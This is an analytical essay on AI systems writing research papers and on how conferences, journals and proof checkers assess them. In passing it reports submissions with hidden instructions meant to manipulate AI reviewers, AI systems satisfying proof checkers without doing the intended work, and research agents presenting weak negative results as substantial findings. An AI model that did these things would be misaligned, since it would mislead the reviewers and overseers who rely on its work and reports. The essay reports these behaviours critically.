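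Intology describes Zochi as the first AI system to "independently" pass peer review at a conference of this rank. People gave it only a general field, "novel jailbreaking methods", and Zochi chose the direction, designed and tested the method, and wrote the text. However, Intology says in the same announcement that its staff made the figures, held several rounds of internal review, verified all the results and code, corrected minor writing errors, and replied to the reviewers without Zochi's help.

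The checks and the replies to reviewers matter most here. The worst faults in The AI Scientist's workshop paper were in its code, and careful checking before submission can catch such faults. Replies to reviewers can also change the outcome. So the ACL result is good evidence that Zochi can do research that holds up when competent people check it, but it doesn't show how Zochi's papers would do without those people.

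Intology submitted a single paper because it considered this one valuable enough. That saved the reviewers work, but Intology doesn't say in its announcement how many projects Zochi had completed by then or whether ACL's reviewers knew about Zochi. The listed authors are human, and Intology recommends crediting AI systems in the acknowledgements.

### A conference for AI authors and AI reviewers

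Agents4Science avoided the question of disclosure by making AI authorship a condition of entry. The AI system had to do the coding, the figures and the writing, much like the sole first author of an ordinary paper, while people could offer ideas and check the output. Papers went through one round of review with no replies from authors. All reviews were public, and authors could still publish the same work elsewhere.

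The organisers, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025), reported the results in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*. Of 315 submissions, 62 were incomplete. Three AI reviewers, based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, scored each of the other 253 from 1 to 6 under the NeurIPS guidelines. The 79 papers with an average score of at least 4.0 went to one human expert each, who didn't see the AI reviews. The organisers then used both sets of reviews to choose 48 papers for the online conference on 22 October 2025.

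The AI reviewers had identical instructions but very different standards. GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30, Claude 3.0 and Gemini 4.23. The organisers had calibrated the prompt on ICLR papers by tuning it to raise the correlation with human scores. Correlation stays the same if a reviewer adds two points to every paper, so tuning for it doesn't correct a reviewer that is too strict or too lenient. A paper could reach the human stage with a 6 from Gemini and a 3 from each of the others.

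On the 79 papers that went to experts, GPT-5's scores differed from the human scores by 0.91 points on average, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. The top score on the NeurIPS form is 6, so if Gemini nearly always scored papers higher than the experts did, the experts' scores can't have averaged much more than 3.3. On that form, 3 is "borderline reject" and 4 is "borderline accept", so the experts apparently thought that a typical paper from the AI reviewers' top third wasn't good enough to accept.

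The experts saw none of the 174 papers below the cutoff, so nobody knows how many good ones the AI reviewers rejected. The gaps also mostly reflect differences in strictness, and the report doesn't give correlations that would show whether the AI reviewers and the experts ranked the papers similarly.

The written reviews varied in quality. One AI reviewer noticed that a paper gave the same statistic as 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table, and all three noticed that another paper's abstract contradicted its results. But Gemini described one submission as "groundbreaking" and "technically flawless", while the human expert suspected that its authors had left experiments unfinished or shown only the good results.

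Authors also reported how much of the work AI had done. AI had done at least 95% of the work at every stage, from the hypothesis to the writing, in 23.3% of submissions and 14.9% of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better papers involved more human guidance. These shares correspond to acceptance rates of about 12% for the papers done almost entirely by AI and 21% for the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The shares were almost equal for papers in which AI had done more than half of the work at every stage (56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of accepted papers).

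An automated check searched the web for every reference in the 253 papers and flagged at least one possibly invented reference in 142 of them. Some of the flagged references may exist but be hard to find, though authors complained that many of the AI's references were invented or only loosely relevant. Another check found two papers with hidden instructions meant to manipulate the AI reviewers, and the organisers rejected both.

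### How the established venues responded

Conferences and journals with human authors have since tightened their rules. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair of ICLR 2026, told Scientific American that the main conference doesn't allow purely AI-written papers and that authors must state how they used AI. In *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 describes measures at three other venues, including *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a volunteer-run journal, and arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before or without peer review.

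| Date | Venue | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | arXiv | One-year ban for all authors of a paper with clear evidence that nobody checked a language model's output |
| 2026 conference | NeurIPS, position papers | People must write the substance of the paper, and AI may only polish it |
| July 2026 | TMLR | Yearly limit on submissions per author, and an AI review alongside the human ones |
| August 2026 | TMLR | Papers must communicate their findings clearly |

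These measures mostly deal with who wrote a paper and how carefully, and rules about who wrote it are hard to enforce. Sui conceded that conferences and journals usually have no reliable way to detect AI-generated papers. NeurIPS ran the AI-text detector Pangram on the 971 submissions to its position-paper track, which argue for a point of view instead of reporting experiments. Pangram labelled 273 (28%) as entirely AI-written. NeurIPS acknowledged that the results depend on the detector's settings. When Pangram examined the text in medium-sized passages, the share of papers with an AI score of 90% or more fell from 42.7% to 12.7%.

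ICLR's ban on *purely* AI-written papers is also open to interpretation. It would clearly have covered The AI Scientist's three workshop papers if they had been submitted to the main conference, but it might not cover a paper like Zochi's, whose figures were made by people.

The arXiv rule relies on evidence in the paper itself, such as invented references or a chatbot's remarks left in the text, rather than on detectors. Thomas Dietterich, who heads the site's computer science section, explained that everyone who signs a paper is responsible for all of it, however it was produced. After the ban, the authors' new papers must be accepted by a peer-reviewed venue before they can appear on the site. The rule should catch careless authors, but it won't catch a system that checks its references and runs the wrong experiment.

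Invented references are also a growing problem outside machine learning. Researchers at Columbia University found that about 4 in every 10,000 biomedical papers from 2023 in the archive PubMed Central contained at least one invented reference. By early 2026, the rate had risen to about 57 in every 10,000.

TMLR's submissions tripled in a year, and its single-author submissions rose thirteenfold. The share of papers its editors rejected without sending them to reviewers rose from about 6% in 2023 to about 53% by September 2026. Under the new limits, someone who always writes alone can submit two papers a year, while authors who always work in groups of nine can submit nine. Each paper now comes with an AI review that covers only whether the evidence supports the claims and makes no recommendation. When TMLR announced the rule on clarity, it wrote that papers produced almost entirely by current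 AI systems would probably fail it.

Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and one of TMLR's editors-in-chief, suggested to Undark that journals and conferences check AI-written research more directly by examining its code and logs. Shah co-authored the study that tested how much an auditor misses without them.

### Asking authors about their own papers

In August 2026, Shah tried questioning the authors instead. During two weeks in charge of incoming papers, Shah picked ten that TMLR was about to reject without review and invited their authors to a conversation. One withdrew the paper, one was too busy and one didn't turn up. The other seven included students, a university teacher and independent researchers, most of whom had written their papers alone.

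Shah asked about the basics, such as the problem the paper addresses and the meaning of its symbols, and then about technical details. 机器之心 summarises the answers, which Shah published on TMLR's blog on 16 September:

- One author answered everything.
- Three could explain the general idea but struggled with the details.
- Three couldn't answer the basic questions. Two of them seemed to understand almost nothing in their papers, and the third couldn't find where the paper supported key results from its abstract.

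Two authors who had failed the basic questions later emailed answers, and Pangram rated both emails as entirely AI-written. While explaining the paper's analysis, another author unwittingly described p-hacking, which means varying an analysis until the result looks statistically significant.

Shah chose papers that were already heading for rejection, so the three-in-seven rate can't be generalized to all TMLR submissions. The conversations showed that some people submit papers they can't vouch for, but didn't establish who or what had written the papers. Reviewers who assume that an author ran the described experiment and can explain it are sometimes wrong, even when the paper has a human name on it.

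The author who answered every question had made a serious mistake in one of the paper's main conclusions, and admitted it when Shah pointed it out. TMLR rejected that paper too, but invited a corrected version. So an author who understands a paper can still get a result wrong, but is able to recognise the error and fix it.

Shah spent 20 to 25 hours on the conversations and the reading for them, too long to repeat for thousands of submissions. Shah and three colleagues have since tested an automated exam called greCAPTCHA, which generates questions from a paper and has the author answer them under supervision. In a trial, 31 researchers each answered questions about their own paper and one they didn't know. The scores separated the two cases with an AUC of 0.90, or 0.934 without the multiple-choice questions, whose answers people could find by searching the PDF. One participant had an AI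 system explain the whole unfamiliar paper beforehand and still scored 1.3 on it, compared with 51 on their own paper.

Even so, the exam could misjudge about one genuine author in five. Some participants pointed out that they couldn't answer for parts their co-authors had written, and others worried about people who type slowly or write English as a second language. The exam tests whether a person can defend a paper, and for a paper by The AI Scientist or Carl, that person would have to be someone at the company that built the system.

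### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematical proofs can be checked without relying on reviewers or authors. A mathematician or an AI system can write a theorem and its proof in the programming language Lean, and a program then checks that every step follows from the previous ones. The outcome doesn't depend on who wrote the accompanying paper or how persuasive it is. Machine-learning experiments have no check this strong. An auditor can rerun the code, as the developers of ScientistTwo did, but that shows only that the code gives the same result.

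On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, with results on 372 mathematical problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three of them the next day over a sign error. The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026), from the financial news site 金融界, adds that OpenAI revised 14 others to repair proofs, correct statements, clarify assumptions and update a citation.

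*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on Xena, a blog by mathematicians who work with Lean, reports that about 45% of the manuscripts came with Lean code and that the three withdrawn ones did not. This is what one would expect, but the main reason to trust a checked proof is how the check works. The withdrawals are weak evidence by themselves because all three go back to a single error, and more than half of the manuscripts had no Lean code, so a randomly placed error would probably have been among those.

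However, the check covers only what is written in Lean, which may differ from what the paper claims. In a passage that theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted on the social network Mastodon, Xena counts 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13%, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One manuscript presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the paper. Xena calls the corollary itself impressive and notes that OpenAI never claimed the code covered every main result.

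This resembles the mismatch in The AI Scientist's workshop paper, where the text described one penalty and the code applied another. An outsider can find this one more easily, because a mathematician can compare two statements of a theorem without following the proof, which may be hundreds of pages long. To find the misplaced penalty, somebody had to get the experiment's code and work out what it did.

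Xena recommends a few tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code, partly because AI systems sometimes look for ways to satisfy a checker without doing the intended work. As of November 2026, nobody had run those tests systematically on OpenAI's release. In August, Lean's developers described a bug in its checking program that could have let a false proof through.

A proof checker doesn't assess credit or importance either. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026) reports complaints from mathematicians that earlier OpenAI papers broke the field's academic norms. OpenAI replied that it takes responsibility for the correctness of its results and would make small updates to the paper in question.

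The startup Axiom combines both kinds of checking. Its system translates a problem into Lean and looks for a proof, and a separate program verifies every step (Axios, *AI math startup's proofs land in peer-reviewed journals*, 2026). Human mathematicians then write the accompanying explanation. By May 2026, peer-reviewed journals had accepted some of the resulting papers. Because a computer had already checked the proofs, the reviewers could concentrate on whether the theorems were new, interesting and clearly explained.

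## What one acceptance is evidence of

The main strength of the experiment is that the pipeline's developers had no control over the reviewers at the ICBINB workshop, whereas they choose the prompt and threshold of the pipeline's own reviewer. Lu and colleagues call blind peer review perhaps "the ultimate and fairest test" of their system's work and compare it to the Turing test, in which a machine passes if a judge can't tell its written answers from a person's. The reviewers judged all 43 submissions without knowing which three a machine had written, and nobody had edited those three.

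By this reasoning, one success is enough to show that an AI system can take a broad topic and return a finished paper that workshop reviewers would score above their threshold, which a sceptic could still doubt before 2025. Failed papers don't change this, however many there are. The missing meta-review hardly matters, since the organisers said they would probably have accepted the paper.

One acceptance shows that the system can produce a paper that passes peer review, but not how often it succeeds, whether readers can rely on its next paper, or whether this one's findings are true. In the article's conclusion, Lu and colleagues claim more, writing that the success demonstrates "AI's growing capacity for scientific reasoning". To demonstrate that, the paper would have to be right as well as convincing. Convincing the judge is the whole task in a Turing test, but in peer review it is only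 a sign that the work may be sound. Here, the code had run a different experiment from the one the paper described. In the supplement, Lu and colleagues more cautiously advise readers not to take the system's papers at face value and to treat them as "hints of promising ideas".

Proof that an AI-written paper can be accepted matters most to the people who run conferences, because a system that rarely succeeds can still get many papers accepted if it produces each one quickly. The accepted paper took up to 15 hours to produce. Jodi Schneider, an information scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told Scientific American that a graduate student might need a full semester for a first accepted workshop paper. Yanan Sui of ICLR expects AI-written papers to make things "much worse" for reviewers. Aaron Schein, one of ICBINB's organisers, doesn't think anybody can take away people's ability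 to generate them. Jeff Clune, who helped lead the AI Scientist project, also expects "a lot of slop and garbage" at first, but predicts that AI systems will eventually be far better at science than people.

### One success in three

Three papers reveal very little about a success rate. Suppose that each submission has the same chance *p* of acceptance. A 95% interval for *p* leaves out the values that would make the observed result too surprising. At the lower limit, the chance of at least one acceptance in three is only 2.5%:

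1 − (1 − *p*)³ = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 0.8%.

At the upper limit, the chance of at most one acceptance is 2.5%:

(1 − *p*)³ + 3*p*(1 − *p*)² = 0.025, so *p* ≈ 90.6%.

The result is therefore compatible with any success rate from about 1% to 91%. The table shows how often three submissions would lead to each outcome at a few rates in that range.

| Chance per paper | None accepted | One accepted | Two or three accepted |
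|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 86% | 14% | 1% |
| 20% | 51% | 38% | 10% |
| 70% | 3% | 19% | 78% |

A system with a 20% chance of acceptance per paper would get at least one of three papers accepted 49% of the time. Three papers of average quality for this workshop, each with a 70% chance, would get at most one acceptance 22% of the time. So the system could be as good as the workshop's typical author but unlucky, or much worse and somewhat lucky. The observed result, exactly one acceptance in three, is about twice as likely at 20% as at 70%. Schneider made the same point less formally, saying that a mediocre graduate student could surely get one paper in three into a venue that accepts 70%.

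Even this wide interval applies only to papers that the team had picked. If the 34 write-ups that reviewers never saw are included, the share that would have passed could be anywhere from 3% to 95%.

### What a lenient venue can show

How much an acceptance should change a reader's mind depends on how much more often the venue accepts good papers than weak ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a workshop accepts 85% of good papers and 55% of weak ones. If half of its submissions are good, it accepts 70% overall, as ICBINB did. A reader who gives a paper a 20% chance of being good then learns that the workshop accepted it. By Bayes' rule, the chance becomes

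(0.20 × 0.85) / (0.20 × 0.85 + 0.80 × 0.55) = 0.17 / 0.61 ≈ 28%.

The paper is still probably weak. Acceptance by a NeurIPS committee would raise the same 20% to about 41%, given the error rates from the two-committee experiment. Rejection by the invented workshop would lower the 20% to 8%, a bigger change than acceptance there would bring, because a lenient venue rejects few good papers.

With three submissions, "at least one acceptance" is an even easier standard to meet. The invented workshop would accept at least one paper 91% of the time if all three were weak, and 99.7% of the time if all three were good. An experiment that aims for at least one acceptance, as this one did, would very likely succeed either way. The full record is more informative, because exactly one acceptance in three would happen 33% of the time with three weak papers and 6% of the time with three good ones. Readers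 can make this comparison only because the team also disclosed its two failures.

The team found serious faults in the code behind the accepted paper, so readers don't need to infer the paper's soundness from its review scores. The three favourable reviews can't outweigh those faults, because the reviewers hadn't seen the code.

### Producing a paper and recognising it

Lu and colleagues maintain that their filtering only saved money, since the system would have written the same papers anyway. This is mostly right as a claim about who wrote the papers, as a rough calculation from information theory shows. Choosing one manuscript from 24 conveys at most log₂ 24 ≈ 4.6 bits of information, about as much as five yes-or-no answers. Choosing one idea from 25 and one experiment from 8 brings the total to about 12 bits. Twelve yes-or-no answers are far too few to specify a four-page paper, so its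 content must have come from the system.

There are two small exceptions. The system couldn't have written the pest paper without the dataset people had prepared for it. Sakana AI also wrote in 2025 that the team had encouraged the system to repeat each paper's selected experiments several times. If people encouraged repeats only for experiments they had already picked, an unfiltered run would have produced slightly different papers.

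The defence doesn't cover the skill of recognising good drafts, because someone still had to decide which ones to send. Suppose that 1 in 10 of a system's drafts could pass review. A draft picked at random would pass 10% of the time, but an expert who could always spot a good draft would find at least one among 24 independent drafts 92% of the time. The system is the same in both cases, so the difference comes from the expert's selection. Two of the team's three choices failed, so its selection may have helped less than the expert's does in this example.

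Choosing which papers to submit also took a lot of work. According to the article's list of contributions, Yutaro Yamada, Robert Lange and Shengran Hu read and validated many generated papers to select the submissions. In the abstract of their workshop talk, Yamada and colleagues name the time needed to verify AI output as a remaining challenge. Without this selection, the team would have had to send all 37 write-ups to a workshop that received only 40 other papers, leaving the reviewers to sort through them.

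A fully autonomous system would have to do that sorting itself. In the 2024 version, the language model rated its own ideas, but the ratings were little help in choosing among them. In one published run on grokking, the model gave 11 of its first 13 ideas a 9 out of 10 for interest and the other two an 8. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the system lacks the "taste" of an expert who can tell whether a strange result is a bug or a discovery.

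They also report a case, which they call anecdotal, in which one of the system's ideas closely resembled work that a human team later published in the journal *Physica D* to some acclaim. The 2024 runs produced about 600 ideas, and the resemblance could be seen only after people had independently done the work, and done it better. This is also evidence that the system can produce a good idea, but not that it can tell which of its ideas are good.

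Maria Liakata, who studies language processing at Queen Mary University of London, told Scientific American that the approach lacked "any real novelty". Liakata expects the future to lie in systems whose work people can examine and contribute to, rather than in fully autonomous discovery. The way the team chose its submissions fits the first of these fairly well.

### Which results become public

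*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* makes selective reporting a central objection to using blind review as a test of AI systems. Companies have little reason to announce rejections, and papers are easy to generate, so a developer can submit many and report only the ones that are accepted. An acceptance is then weak evidence of how reliably the system does good research.

Sakana AI largely avoided this problem by sending three papers to a single venue and reporting every outcome. But its openness can't correct for results that other groups don't report. Suppose ten groups each submit three papers, and each paper has a 10% chance of acceptance. Each group then has a 27% chance of at least one acceptance, and there is a 96% chance that at least one group succeeds. If only the successful groups report their results, the public hears about two or three groups on average and never learns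 about the rest.

The announcements in the spring of 2025 fit this pattern, though they don't prove it. R&D World (2025) covered Sakana AI's result and added a note on 17 March because Autoscience said its system Carl had reached a similar milestone earlier. Competition to be first encourages other groups to report successes, but a group whose papers had all failed would have had no reason to contact the magazine. Agents4Science is more useful for estimating success rates because anyone can look up its submissions and how the reviewers judged them.

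### A failed method at a workshop for failures

ICBINB asked for negative results, which the system often produces because its ideas usually fail. Lu and colleagues also tailored the system's writing instructions to the workshop and its focus on negative results. This wasn't unfair, since human authors also adapt their papers to a venue, but it makes the result harder to generalise to venues that expect a method to work.

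Sakana AI's reply, that science needs a dependable place for negative results, is a good argument for the workshop, but it applies only to ideas that somebody has properly tested. A method can fail because the idea is wrong or because the code is faulty. Suppose that a pipeline implements half of its ideas correctly, that one idea in five would work if implemented correctly, and that faulty code never produces an apparent success. Out of 100 experiments, 10 succeed, 40 fail because the idea is wrong, and 50 fail because of the code. Only 40 of the 90 negative results, or 44%, are evidence about the idea. A reviewer who sees only the paper can't easily tell which ones those are.

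Authors can help by showing that their experiment could have detected a success. In the workshop paper, a plot of how much the hidden state changed from step to step might have shown that the penalty was acting on something else. A workshop for negative results could require such checks.

Agents built on newer models still settle for weak negative results. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* describes two agents based on Claude Opus 4.8, each given six days to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. They started with reasonable hypotheses, similar to those the human authors first considered. But they rejected these after tests on small datasets, many of them artificial or hand-built, and dropped their most ambitious goals within ten hours. Both then presented weak negative results as substantial findings. One tried a few signals from inside a model, found that none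 worked, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, an author of the corresponding human paper, called this "a huge leap".

### A test that would show more

Margaret Mitchell, a computer scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, told *Nature* that "how to evaluate A.I. agents at all is an open research area" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine's report on Agents4Science). Still, the weaknesses of the workshop experiment suggest how to design a better one.

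The developers would fix the number of papers in advance and publish every outcome, much as medical researchers register a trial before it starts. They would need far more than three papers. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between acceptance rates of 70% for human papers and 50% for AI papers, they would need a little over 90 of each. At three reviews per paper, the AI papers alone would require about 280 reviews. A workshop the size of ICBINB could not handle that many, so the developers would have to recruit and pay reviewers or spread the papers over several venues that had agreed to take part.

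One group of papers could be a random sample of everything the system finished, and another could be the papers its own reviewer ranked highest, with nobody choosing among them by hand. The first group's human scores would measure how well the system produces papers, and the difference between the two groups' scores would measure how well it recognises good ones. The developers would have to settle the reviewer's prompt and threshold before any human scores arrived.

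Human-written papers on the same theme and of similar length would serve as controls, and the same people would review both kinds without knowing which was which. Afterwards, the reviewers could guess which papers a machine had written, to check whether the blinding had worked.

Independent researchers would then inspect the code behind all the papers, including the human ones. The AI Scientist's developers found the faults in its workshop paper because they looked for them, and nobody knows how many of the human papers accepted at ICBINB would pass the same inspection. If a fifth of the human papers also had code that didn't match the text, a similar rate among AI papers would look less alarming.

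For at least some of the papers, other researchers would also repeat the main experiment from its written description, because rerunning the original code would repeat any mistakes in it. For the workshop paper, this would mean training a small network on arithmetic expressions, with the penalty applied to the hidden state and no examples shared between the training and test data. This would take a modest amount of work and would finally test the idea in the paper's title.

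Few groups could afford all of this, but a smaller test with more thorough reviewers can answer some of the same questions. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* calls its version a shadow evaluation. The agents worked on research questions from two NeurIPS 2026 submissions that weren't yet public, so they couldn't look up the answers. Each agent had $3,000 to spend on calls to the language model, plus an allowance for graphics processors. The researchers who wrote the two submissions had spent months on the same questions, and they graded the agents' results as they would a conference submission.

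The agents completed nearly all of the engineering without help, and each produced at least a minor finding that interested the original authors. But the papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, and both graders were confident in their rejections. Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators had estimated the chance of a "weak accept" or better, and their median estimate was 30%. The study also reports its pilot runs and every human intervention, including a 24-hour extension and a request to make the papers more readable. Nearly all the same weaknesses appeared in a further run on one of the questions, which used GPT-5.6 Sol and different software.

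The graders knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. The study also had no human controls. Two rejections, like one acceptance in three, are a small sample. By the same calculation as before, they are compatible with a success rate of up to 84%. The researchers plan to repeat the test on more papers and with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5.
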